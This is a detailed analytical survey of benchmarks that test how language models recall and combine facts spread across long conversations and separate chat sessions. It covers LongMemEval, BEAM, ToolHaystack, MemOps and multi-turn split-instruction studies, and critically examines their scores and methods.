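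The first score column leaves out ChapterBreak and the others include it.

The name-list scenario shows how much a model can lose this way. The user gives five names, at 0%, 18%, 36%, 54% and 72% of the span, and asks for all of them at 90%. With a span of 200,000 tokens, the question comes at about token 180,000. A 128,000-token window then reaches back to about token 52,000, so the names at tokens 0 and 36,000 are gone. Even perfect retrieval would find only three names out of five, for a score of 60%. GPT-4o-mini, which has a window of that size, scored 60%, 60% and 40% in its three repetitions. (GPT-4o scored 80% twice with the same window size, so this estimate is slightly too strict.)

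At 500,000 tokens, only the last name would remain, and the highest possible score would be 20%. The sharp fall in GPT-4 turbo's overall score beyond 120,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence about its ability to search.

Mixtral 8x22B scored zero on all 33 tests, even though a span of 32,000 tokens fits easily into its window, so the window's size can't explain the result. In one test, it made up an entire conversation between a waiter and a customer when it should have confirmed that it understood the instructions. Its failure on every test, including recalling a favourite colour, suggests that it stopped functioning properly as a chatbot.

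Scores for GPT-4 turbo, Claude and Gemini rose between 32,000 and 120,000 tokens, which is surprising if longer conversations are harder. The rises of five or six percentage points could be noise, since the published standard deviations for these scores are mostly about nine. A real improvement is also plausible, because longer spans contain more trivia and put the earlier repetitions of the same scenario further away.

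Those earlier repetitions are probably the most confusing distractors in the benchmark. Before each new repetition, the user tells the model to disregard the previous one, but the old messages stay in the history. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues found models listing names from an earlier repetition. Some models retrieved the instruction to forget and then said they didn't know the user's favourite colour. In one spy test, Gemini 1.5 Pro described five meetings with five different people. Each test has only three people, so at least two of the five must have come from another repetition.

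A memory system helps most when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window. At 500,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B scored 2% alone and 44% with GoodAI's memory system, while GPT-4 turbo's score rose from 9% to 28%. At 120,000 tokens, where GPT-4 turbo still had the relevant messages in its context, the memory system lowered its score from 53% to 45%.

### Interleaved tests in 2026

Zeng and colleagues ran the GoodAI tests in October 2026 with several memory systems, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has a window of one million tokens. Their own system, Hippocam, replaces completed work with summaries of what later work may need. It scored 85.1% on isolated tests and 88.7% on interleaved ones with a span of 32,000 tokens. The other systems' interleaved scores included 50.4% for Letta, 34.0% for HiAgent and 3.3% for mem0.

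Letta and HiAgent both did worse with interleaving than without it. But HiAgent's prompt could hold only 8,192 tokens, so it had to rely on summaries for most of a 32,000-token span. It may have done worse because of what the summaries left out.

Zeng and colleagues also removed Hippocam's instructions to keep only what serves its current purpose. The share of trivia it retained rose from 14% to 63%. Its score fell by 7.3 points on isolated tests and by 23.1 points on interleaved ones, as expected if retained distractors do harm. But each score comes from a single run, a paired test on the interleaved results gave $p = 0.11$, and some of the differences came from answer style or grading. Zeng and colleagues give no GoodAI score for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without a memory system, so their results don't show whether a current model with a large context window still does worse when tasks are interleaved.

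*Reconstructing the Right Episode* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related difficulty with SCALE-QA. SCALE-QA's questions are ordinary requests that depend on linked facts from earlier in one long thread, where topics mix without marked boundaries. Both search-based systems and long-context models struggled. A method that first divided the thread into coherent episodes scored 5.6 to 17.6 points higher than the best alternative, depending on the model. This suggests that part of the problem is working out which messages belong together, for example, which messages about a dinner concern the same one.

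### Maths questions during a ball game

In the *MARS-Bench* scenario (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), two friends can't watch a basketball or ice-hockey game on television, so they follow it live through written updates. The user sends a few lines of play-by-play text at a time and asks for the current score. Other questions require the model to find who scored during a certain period, or to work out who would be leading if the top scorer had missed every shot.

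The benchmark covers 120 games, averaging about 33 turns each, where a turn is a user message and its reply. Thirty of the games also include unrelated maths questions, three in each quarter or period. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers against checklists drawn from the official game records.

| Model | Follow format rules | Find events | Combine events | Combine events, with maths in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
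| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 87.1 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 43.3 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| o1 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 45.3 | 46.2 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 36.1 |

The last two columns use the same kinds of question, and the scores in the last column exclude the maths answers. Averaged over all 30 models tested, the scores are 35.7 without the maths questions and 34.9 with them, so the interruptions seem to have made almost no difference. This comparison is only rough, because Yang and colleagues did not run the same games with and without the maths questions.

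Accuracy did fall as the conversations went on. These are the scores for finding events:

| Model | Turn 8 | Turn 16 | Turn 24 | Turn 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 77.8 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 |
| o1 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 12.8 |

Later questions can cover more of the game, which may itself make them harder. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues asked about the first quarter after one, two, three and four quarters of play. Between the first and fourth quarters, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 91% to 88%, o1's from 82% to 62%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 62% to 33%. The text added in between described more baskets by the same players, so it was much more similar to the tested material than a maths question would be.

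### When earlier replies help

The model's own replies mattered more here than in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, because they contained intermediate results. Yang and colleagues gave models the same quarter of a game in one, ten or twenty messages and asked for the score after each message. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5% with one message to 53% with ten and 77% with twenty. If the previous reply has the right score, the model needs to add only the latest baskets. (The averages for ten and twenty messages also seem to include early questions, when there were few points to count.)

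A wrong reply can have the opposite effect. In one game, o3-mini got the first score right but made a mistake in its third reply. Its later answers were also wrong, and it gave a final score of 33–30 when the actual score was 50–49. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to use its previous answers instead of the original play-by-play. Every fact could still have been in the model's context.

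### Does the chat format draw attention away from the facts?

Yang and colleagues also presented one quarter's text in one, ten or twenty turns and asked for statistics about the whole quarter. From one turn to twenty, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% for o1 and from 86% to 31% for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, but rose from 90% to 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They looked for an explanation in attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes when a model generates the next one. For input token $x_i$, they calculated

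$$\text{Score}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_i^{(t)},$$

where $A_i^{(t)}$ is the attention that generated token $t$ gives to $x_i$, averaged over the top four layers of the model, and $T$ is the number of generated tokens. The score of a passage is the sum over its tokens.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the score of a line about Kevin Durant missing a shot fell from 0.000714 with one turn to 0.000274 with twenty. Over the same increase in turns, the number of markers that separate messages rose from 4 to 85, and these markers received a large share of the attention. Yang and colleagues suggest that the markers leave less attention for the facts.

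This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The weights for each generated token add up to one, so adding tokens of any kind tends to reduce the weight on the others. The count of 85 suggests that the twenty-turn version contained about twenty replies, in which case the markers weren't the only addition. A low weight also doesn't prove that the model failed to use a fact, particularly when the analysis covers only four layers.

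A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 37.6% with one turn and 36.3% with twenty. Splitting the text hardly affected its score, which also counts against a general explanation. A more direct test would remove the markers, keep the words and replies fixed, and check whether the answers improve.

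## Facts buried among unrelated chat sessions

Most of the tests described so far put everything in one conversation. People who use a chatbot regularly tend to start a new chat for each errand, so the three facts about Ana's dinner might sit in three chats from different weeks, with dozens of chats about other things in between. Each separate chat is called a session. Testers usually assemble a history of sessions in four steps:

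1. They write a question and place each fact it needs in an evidence session.
2. They draw unrelated sessions from a pool.
3. They insert the evidence sessions among the unrelated ones and give every session a date.
4. They ask the question after the last session.

Adding sessions from the pool is an easy way to lengthen a history without changing the question, but the user's chats then have little to do with one another.

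### How LongMemEval builds a history

In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 questions for histories of this kind. They began with 164 attributes of an imaginary user, such as occupation. A language model wrote background stories and draft questions, and human experts filtered and rewrote all of the questions. One question asks how many hours the user works in a peak week. The user mentions in one session that they work 40 hours a week on average, and in another that the peak campaign season adds 10 hours.

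Two language models then wrote each evidence session, one writing the user's turns and the other the assistant's. The simulated user brings up the fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. People checked and edited the sessions. Answering most questions requires more than one session, and some require six.

The filler consists of further simulated chats about attributes that don't conflict with the evidence, and chats from two public collections, ShareGPT and UltraChat. The smaller of the two standard histories has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the larger has 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

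The questions fall into seven types. Six appear below, with GPT-4o's scores on the full smaller history, as listed by supermemory, a company that sells memory software. The seventh type has 30 questions about things the user never mentioned, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

| Type | Example | GPT-4o, full history |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from the assistant | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? | 94.6% |
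| Fact from the user | How long is my commute? | 81.4% |
| Updated fact | Where was my most recent family trip? | 78.2% |
| Dates | How many months since I last visited a museum with a friend? | 45.1% |
| Several sessions | How many musical instruments do I own? | 44.3% |
| Preference | Suggest accessories for my photography (the user has a Sony camera) | 20% |

If GPT-4o found each user fact 81.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would find four facts in $0.814^4 \approx 44\%$ of cases, which matches its score on questions that need several sessions. The match may be a coincidence, because counting instruments also requires deciding what qualifies and recognizing that a drum set the user wants to sell still belongs to them. Preference questions need only one session but have the lowest score, so the number of sessions can't fully explain the scores.

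### What the unrelated sessions cost in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested models on the full smaller history and on the evidence sessions alone, each with and without Chain-of-Note. This technique makes the model write notes on each item before it answers.

| Model | Evidence only | Full history | Evidence only, with notes | Full history, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 64.0% |
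| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 33.4% | 84.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 45.4% | 71.0% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 70.2% | 38.0% | 72.2% | 34.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 66.0% | 34.2% | 65.2% | 32.4% |

Without notes, GPT-4o scored 87% when given only the evidence sessions and 26.4 percentage points lower when given the full history. The often-quoted "30% drop" is relative to that 87%. GPT-4o failed 13% of the questions even without the unrelated sessions. If it failed the same questions again with the full history, they account for about a third of its errors there. The evidence sessions also contain many irrelevant turns, so the gap measures only the effect of adding whole sessions.

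The Llama results show that a model's performance on short conversations may not predict its performance on long histories. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B version when given only the evidence, but 12 points lower when given the full history. Having the 70B model take notes raised its evidence-only score by about ten points but lowered its full-history score by five, perhaps because notes on 50 sessions are themselves a lot of text to read.

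A longer history need not lower the score if a search step removes the filler first. Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search component that returned ten exchanges from the larger history, which had about ten times as many sessions as the smaller one. GPT-4o scored 72.0% with this component, compared with 64.0% when it read the whole smaller history. The amount of text GPT-4o had to read evidently mattered more than the amount in storage.

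However, a memory system can fail even with little filler. In August 2024, annotators typed histories of only three to six sessions into ChatGPT, then asked 97 of the questions in a new chat. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o received the same short history as text. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chats went on.

### Does LongMemEval still separate leading models?

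The choice of main model hardly affects the score when the models use a strong memory system. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) kept one memory system fixed and changed the main model. Of the eight models, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 95.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowest at 92.2%, a difference of 17 answers out of 500. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by two answers, which a second run could easily reverse. A later model could improve on GPT-5.5 by at most 22 answers.

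The range is so narrow partly because of which models are in it. Zhu and Wu list nine models in their set-up, but GPT-5.4-mini is missing from the LongMemEval results. On LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long conversations, it scored 81.1%, seven points below every other model. Still, a small model can come close to the leaders on LongMemEval with enough help. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 92.6% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model running locally, with a different memory system. (The 95% in that paper's title comes from a second grading method.)

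Some of the highest published figures measure search results rather than answer accuracy. The widely cited 96.6% for the memory system MemPalace, examined in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026), is the share of questions for which at least one of five search results came from a correct session. A search that found only one of the four sessions needed for the question about musical instruments would get full credit. The 97% that supermemory advertises is also a search measure, but with 20 results.

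Scores for the same product vary widely too. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) reports 94.4% for the company's system, using an algorithm released that April. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports 49.0% for Mem0's open-source software in March, with GPT-5-nano extracting facts and GPT-5-mini answering questions. The software had reduced an average history of about 101,600 tokens to 2,909 tokens of stored facts, so it had probably discarded many details before anyone asked a question. A LongMemEval score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version of the memory system and the answering model.

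Scores differ much more among models that read the whole history. In the same experiments, GPT-5-mini scored 82.4% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2%, a gap of 34 points. On LoCoMo's conversations, which average 16,000 tokens, the gap was only 11 points. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off scored 66.6% on LongMemEval, a point above the best memory system tested. The four open models in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) scored between 19.2% and 38.0%.

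A stronger model can still miss single facts in a history that fits in its context window. *OmniMemBench* (November 2026) uses sessions that include sound and images as well as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given all the sessions in the 128,000-token version, scored 75.0% overall, compared with 59.4% for a simple search-based system. But on questions that look up one fact, Gemini scored 81.6% and the search-based system 98.0%, so the facts could be found. Gemini's advantage came from questions such as summaries (64.2% against 20.5%), where a few search results can't cover enough of the history.

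### The same questions with evidence together and apart

In July 2026, Hao, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison in *MemOps* similar to LongMemEval's evidence-only comparison from 2024, with newer models and 2,006 questions. Each question concerns a short evidence conversation in three parts. In the adjacent condition, the model reads these parts, about 2,600 tokens in all, directly before the question. In the dispersed condition, the parts are scattered among unrelated chats from UltraChat, and the history averages about 61,000 tokens.

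The questions cover facts that the user stated once, facts that the user corrected or asked the assistant to forget, conclusions drawn from several clues, and whole sequences of changes. The last column below includes only questions about facts stated once, which are the closest to plain recall.

| Model | Adjacent | Dispersed | Change, all questions | Change, facts stated once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
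| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 79.4% | −5.6 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 79.8% | −8.1 | −9.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 88.8% | 80.8% | −8.0 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 79.0% | −12.4 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 79.0% | −12.6 | −13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8% | 66.3% | −18.5 | −17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 79.8% | +0.8 | −1.2 |

Hao and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Flash's unusual small rise partly to unstable grading by GPT-4o and partly to how the model answered. It tended to repeat the conversation in detail when the evidence was close by, including values that the user had withdrawn. It lost accuracy like the other six models on facts stated once, which involved no withdrawn values.

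Every model except Gemini 3 Flash scored within two points of 80% in the dispersed condition, whatever its adjacent score. A model with a large drop is therefore not necessarily worse at handling long histories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped more than twice as much as GPT-4o but finished only 0.4 points behind it.

The drop doesn't isolate the effect of the unrelated chats either, because the dispersed histories also contain an average of 5.7 inserted snippets that resemble the evidence. Hao and colleagues attribute any loss to "long-context interference", which is fair if that term covers length, separation and similar distractors together.

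Accuracy fell most on questions that required reconstructing how something changed over time. GPT-4o fell from 86.6% to 39.0% on these, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 92.7% to 59.8%. Judging by the published percentages, there were only about 80 such questions. Both models lost more correct answers in total on a larger group of about 400 questions about which messages stated, changed or withdrew a fact. GPT-4o fell from 78.4% to 60.3% on those, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86.4% to 58.8%. When the question listed candidates to choose from, GPT-4o scored 98% in both conditions.

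*MemTrace* found a similar weakness as a history accumulates. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the full history, its average score fell from 52.3% at the first two checkpoints to 32.6% at the seventh and eighth. Its score for tracing a series of changes fell from 31.5% to 11.0%. Scores fell 26.2 points on questions about a current value but only 12.5 on questions about a past value, and the other two models given the full history also lost more on current values. Outdated values seem to explain this better than distance does, because each update adds another one that the model can mistake for the current value. If distance were the main problem, scores on past values should have fallen more.

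For the memory systems, *MemOps* reports only dispersed scores. GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.5% with a search that returned whole sessions, compared with 79.8% when it read everything, so the search recovered more than half of the 8.1 points the model had lost. A search that returned single turns scored 61.8%, because a message such as a correction often makes no sense without the messages around it. Mem0 scored 54.3%, and MemOS, which comes from the company behind the benchmark, scored 78.5%. Temp-LoRA, which stores the history by adjusting the model's parameters, scored 16.2%.

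### When the model has to act on the facts

*ToolHaystack* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the details for a tool call, a structured request to other software such as a hotel-booking service. Errors matter here because a wrong booking costs money. The user might ask for a hotel without repeating the city and date, which came up in an earlier flight search, with sessions about unrelated tasks in between. The model must choose from five tools and fill in the details correctly. None of the models tested is current.

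| Model | Short version | One earlier fact | Several earlier facts | Average of six scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 72% | 71% | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 3 beta | 67% | 65% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% | 53% | 56% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 59% | 65% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 45% | 54% | 23% |

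GPT-4o did worse when the fact moved to an earlier session, and worse still when the call needed several facts. This pattern was expected, but it wasn't typical. Six of the 15 models did better with several facts than with one, and Qwen2.5-72B did better with several scattered facts than on the short version, which gives all the details within a few turns.

Small samples probably explain much of this. The percentages are consistent with 93 tool calls that need one fact and 52 that need several, so Gemini's nine-point advantage on the second group could easily be chance. The calls also differ between the columns. Kwak and colleagues describe the short version in one place as newly written dialogues for the same tools and in another as an existing benchmark. Either way, its dialogues are not the long ones with the distractors removed, so GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 63% can't be attributed to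 the unrelated sessions alone.

Kwak and colleagues also asked five models to reason step by step before making the call. On calls that needed several facts, all five improved, by 8 to 19 points, and GPT-4o rose from 50% to 69%. On calls that needed one fact, four got slightly worse and one stayed the same. The history was identical with and without the reasoning step, so the models must have been able to retrieve at least some of the facts they had failed to use. This suggests that part of the problem is combining facts, though reasoning may also have helped the models find them.

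### Why 36% is not a measure of recall

GPT-4o's overall score of 35.9% is an average across six scenarios. Only the two in the table above test plain recall, and GPT-4o averaged 56.7% on them. In two others, the user changes a detail, openly or by implication ("I won't be able to leave that early anymore"), so the model has to work out which version still applies. GPT-4o scored 32% and 29% on these.

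In the last two scenarios, the user never gave a necessary detail, and the model should notice this instead of making the call. Even a model with perfect recall would fail if it invented the missing value. GPT-4o scored 22% when the gap was obvious and 20% when similar information disguised it. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on both, which lowered its average to 23% even though it was correct on about half of the calls that required recall.

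Kwak and colleagues also varied how many sessions lay between the evidence and the request:

| Sessions in between | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine commercial models | 94% | 42% | 61% | 75% | 44% | 56% |
| Three general open models | 83% | 25% | 50% | 67% | 33% | 58% |
| Three open models trained for tool use | 33% | 0% | 33% | 42% | 25% | 50% |

The commercial and general open models did best when the evidence came immediately before the request, but accuracy didn't fall steadily with distance. All three groups dipped at a distance of one session and again at four. The percentages are consistent with only four test cases at each distance, and four hard cases at distance one would produce the same dip in every group. The table therefore supports an advantage for very recent evidence but is weak evidence about differences between distances one and five. Adding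 unrelated sessions had a more regular effect, with GPT-4.5 Preview falling from 56% with one unrelated session to 32% with 20.

### BEAM: a longer story instead of filler

Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that unrelated sessions may be too easy to tell apart from the evidence. They built BEAM, a benchmark that lengthens a conversation by continuing the user's story. BEAM has 100 conversations of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 20 questions for each.

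A language model first writes a plan for one imaginary user, with a profile, family and friends, and a timeline. The plan has several stages, each made up of dated points. Models then use these points to write the user's messages, and they also write the assistant's replies. Both sides ask follow-up questions. For a conversation of 10 million tokens, the software links ten plans. A trip abroad might take three plans for the preparations, five for the journey and two for looking back on it. Each new plan builds on summaries of the earlier ones, and the friends and relatives stay the same.

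An irrelevant turn in BEAM is therefore usually about the same person, and often the same project, as the evidence. The questions cover ten abilities, including finding a fact, combining facts from separate places, putting events in order and noticing contradictions. For most of them, a judge model awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point that a good answer should contain. These are the average scores of models given as much of the conversation as they could take:

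| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.133 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.240 | 0.283 | 0.259 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.242 | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.109 |

Scores were poor even at the shortest length, so much of the difficulty does not come from very long histories. Two models scored higher at 500,000 tokens than at 100,000. Each length has its own conversations and questions, so those at 100,000 tokens may have been harder.

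Scores fall at 10 million tokens mostly because the models didn't read the whole conversation. None of the four could take in that much text, so each read only the most recent part, and even a window of one million tokens holds only a tenth of the conversation. Qwen, limited to 128,000 tokens, must have missed most of the text at 500,000 as well. The average also overstates how well models retrieve facts when they read too little of the conversation. Gemini's best result at 10 million tokens was 0.750 on questions about things the user had never mentioned, which a model can easily get right without reading any of the conversation. Without those questions, its average drops from 0.122 to 0.052.

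Tavakoli and colleagues also tested a search that passes the five most similar exchanges to the model. Averaging the four models' published scores shows how differently it affected single and combined facts:

| Task and method | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact, reading | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Find a fact, with search | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
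| Combine facts, reading | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Combine facts, with search | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With search, both scores held steady up to a million tokens. Between one and ten million, the score for finding a fact fell by about a fifth and the score for combining facts fell by more than half. A small loss on each fact would produce this pattern, as in the dinner calculation, and so would a limit of five exchanges that is too small to hold all the evidence. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because each conversation has only two questions of each kind.

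### Longer histories in 2026

BEAM scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, past.dev's *Long-term memory API for AI agents* listed scores of 92.1% at 100,000 tokens and 85.0% at 10 million for the company's own memory system. Among other systems, Hindsight fell from 75.0% to 64.1% over the same range, and Honcho from 63.0% to 40.6%. Mem0, which scored 94.4% on LongMemEval, scored 64.1% on BEAM at a million tokens and 48.6% at 10 million. BEAM therefore still separates memory systems that have similar LongMemEval scores, although the companies' choices of answering model may account for some of the differences.

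*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LongMemEval, replaces chat sessions with records of software agents working on websites. It has 451 questions and histories of about 25 million or 115 million tokens. The best system stored the records as files for a coding agent to search and scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the strongest conventional search. A coding agent that received only the records containing the answer scored 89.7%. That figure leaves out questions with false premises, so the 17-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much the other records lowered the score. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, also reports that an agent searching its own raw logs achieved the best results on the major memory benchmarks.

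## Scattering, length and distance varied one at a time

Adding unrelated sessions to a history or chitchat to a script changes several things at once. A few experiments change only one of them. They spread the facts over several messages without adding chitchat, lengthen the text with almost empty padding, or move the facts further from the question without lengthening the text.

### One request split over several messages

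Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from six kinds of task and cut each into pieces. One instruction says that Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to get 60 (five hours). They presented each instruction in three ways:

- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Concatenated: all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
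- Split: at most one piece per message, with a reply from the model after each. The first message asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later ones supply the numbers.

They ran 15 models ten times on each version. None of the 15 is current. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
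| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, the split version scored 39% lower than the full one. (This is a relative fall, not 39 percentage points.)

The concatenated version rules out the explanation that splitting an instruction loses details. It contains the same pieces as the split version, so missing details would lower its score too, but it averaged 95.1% of the full version's score. Laban and colleagues partly guaranteed that figure by discarding any instruction whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the original in trial runs. This filter strengthens the control because it removes instructions that the splitting had damaged. The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, still reworded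 the pieces during the conversation, but a manual check of about 200 conversations found that simulation errors disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

### Early guesses that the model keeps

Laban and colleagues mainly blame early guessing. A model that receives a vague request often fills in the missing details and offers a complete solution, then builds on that solution even when later messages contradict it. They also found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle, which is closer to a failure of retrieval.

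Three of their smaller tests suggest that retrieval is not the main problem. In the first, they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. If each extra message were another chance to miss a fact, the models should have done far worse with eight pieces than with two.

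The second test was translation. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model had to translate everything received so far. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once, so both must have used the earlier sentences, or at least their own translations of them.

The third test added a closing message that repeated every piece. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the concatenated version, 59.1 with the split version and 76.6 with the split version plus the closing message. A failure to find scattered facts can't explain the remaining 14-point gap from the concatenated score, because the last message contained every fact. The 17.5 points gained are a rough upper estimate of the loss from such failures, because the closing message also gave the model another attempt.

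Laban and colleagues also separated what a model can do at its best from how much its results vary. For the ten scores $S$ on one instruction, they define

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S),$$

and call $A$ aptitude and $U$ unreliability. Splitting lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. These measures exaggerate the contrast on pass-or-fail tasks. A model that goes from ten successes out of ten to six keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Still, the six successes show that the model could find and use the pieces.

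### Replications on 2026 models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the design with 627 instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The newer commercial models seem to lose less, but these figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones, since GPT-4o lost about 28 points out of 100 in the original experiment and 19 here. Chen and colleagues, whose models also included GPT-5.6 Luna, found a large loss from splitting too, so the problem clearly persists.

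Li and colleagues then tested the guessing explanation. They replayed the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". If the guesses in those replies had lowered the score, removing them should have restored it. The average rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, which closed about a seventh of the average gap. Padding the replacements to roughly the length of the original replies made no difference, so the small gain didn't come from a shorter history.

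The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls and fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program contains useful work. On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, though some of these would have changed on any rerun. A row of bare acknowledgements is also an odd history, which may itself do some harm. Guesses that the model keeps therefore do cause failures, but they probably don't explain all of them.

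Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models to wait until the request is complete, then answer as they would a single message. It concludes that this makes the gap "largely closeable", though the exact share closed is uncertain because each task had only about 100 test instructions. The result is more consistent with a habit of answering too early than with an inability to find facts.

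Scattering by itself can't explain any of the drop in a distractor-turn test if the control is an evidence-only conversation, because the facts are just as scattered there. It could explain most of the drop if the control is a single message, as in Myung's tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, splitting the request lowered the score by 36 points, and adding two neutral questions lowered it by 4 more. The guessing mechanism may also matter less when the question comes last. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the first message always states the goal, so the model has something to guess at. If a user mentions Ana's visit and her allergy before asking for anything, the model doesn't yet have a menu to attempt.

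### Longer text with almost nothing in it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did the reverse. They kept all the evidence in one block, so that it was easy to find, and added up to 30,000 tokens of padding. They used four tasks:

- VarSum: the evidence lists the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
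- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics, with worked steps included in the evidence.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- HumanEval: short programming problems.

The padding was either essays by Paul Graham or blank space. A further condition masked the padding, so the model couldn't read it, but later words kept the position numbers they would have had if it were there. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding. "Between" means between the evidence and the question.

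| Model and task | No padding | Essays between | Blank between | Blank before evidence | Masked between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, VarSum | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
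| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's unpadded GSM8K score ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% between experiments, so differences of a few points mean little. Mistral's 30-point loss on GSM8K probably comes from a small sample, since the published scores in that series are all even whole percentages, as they would be with 50 questions.

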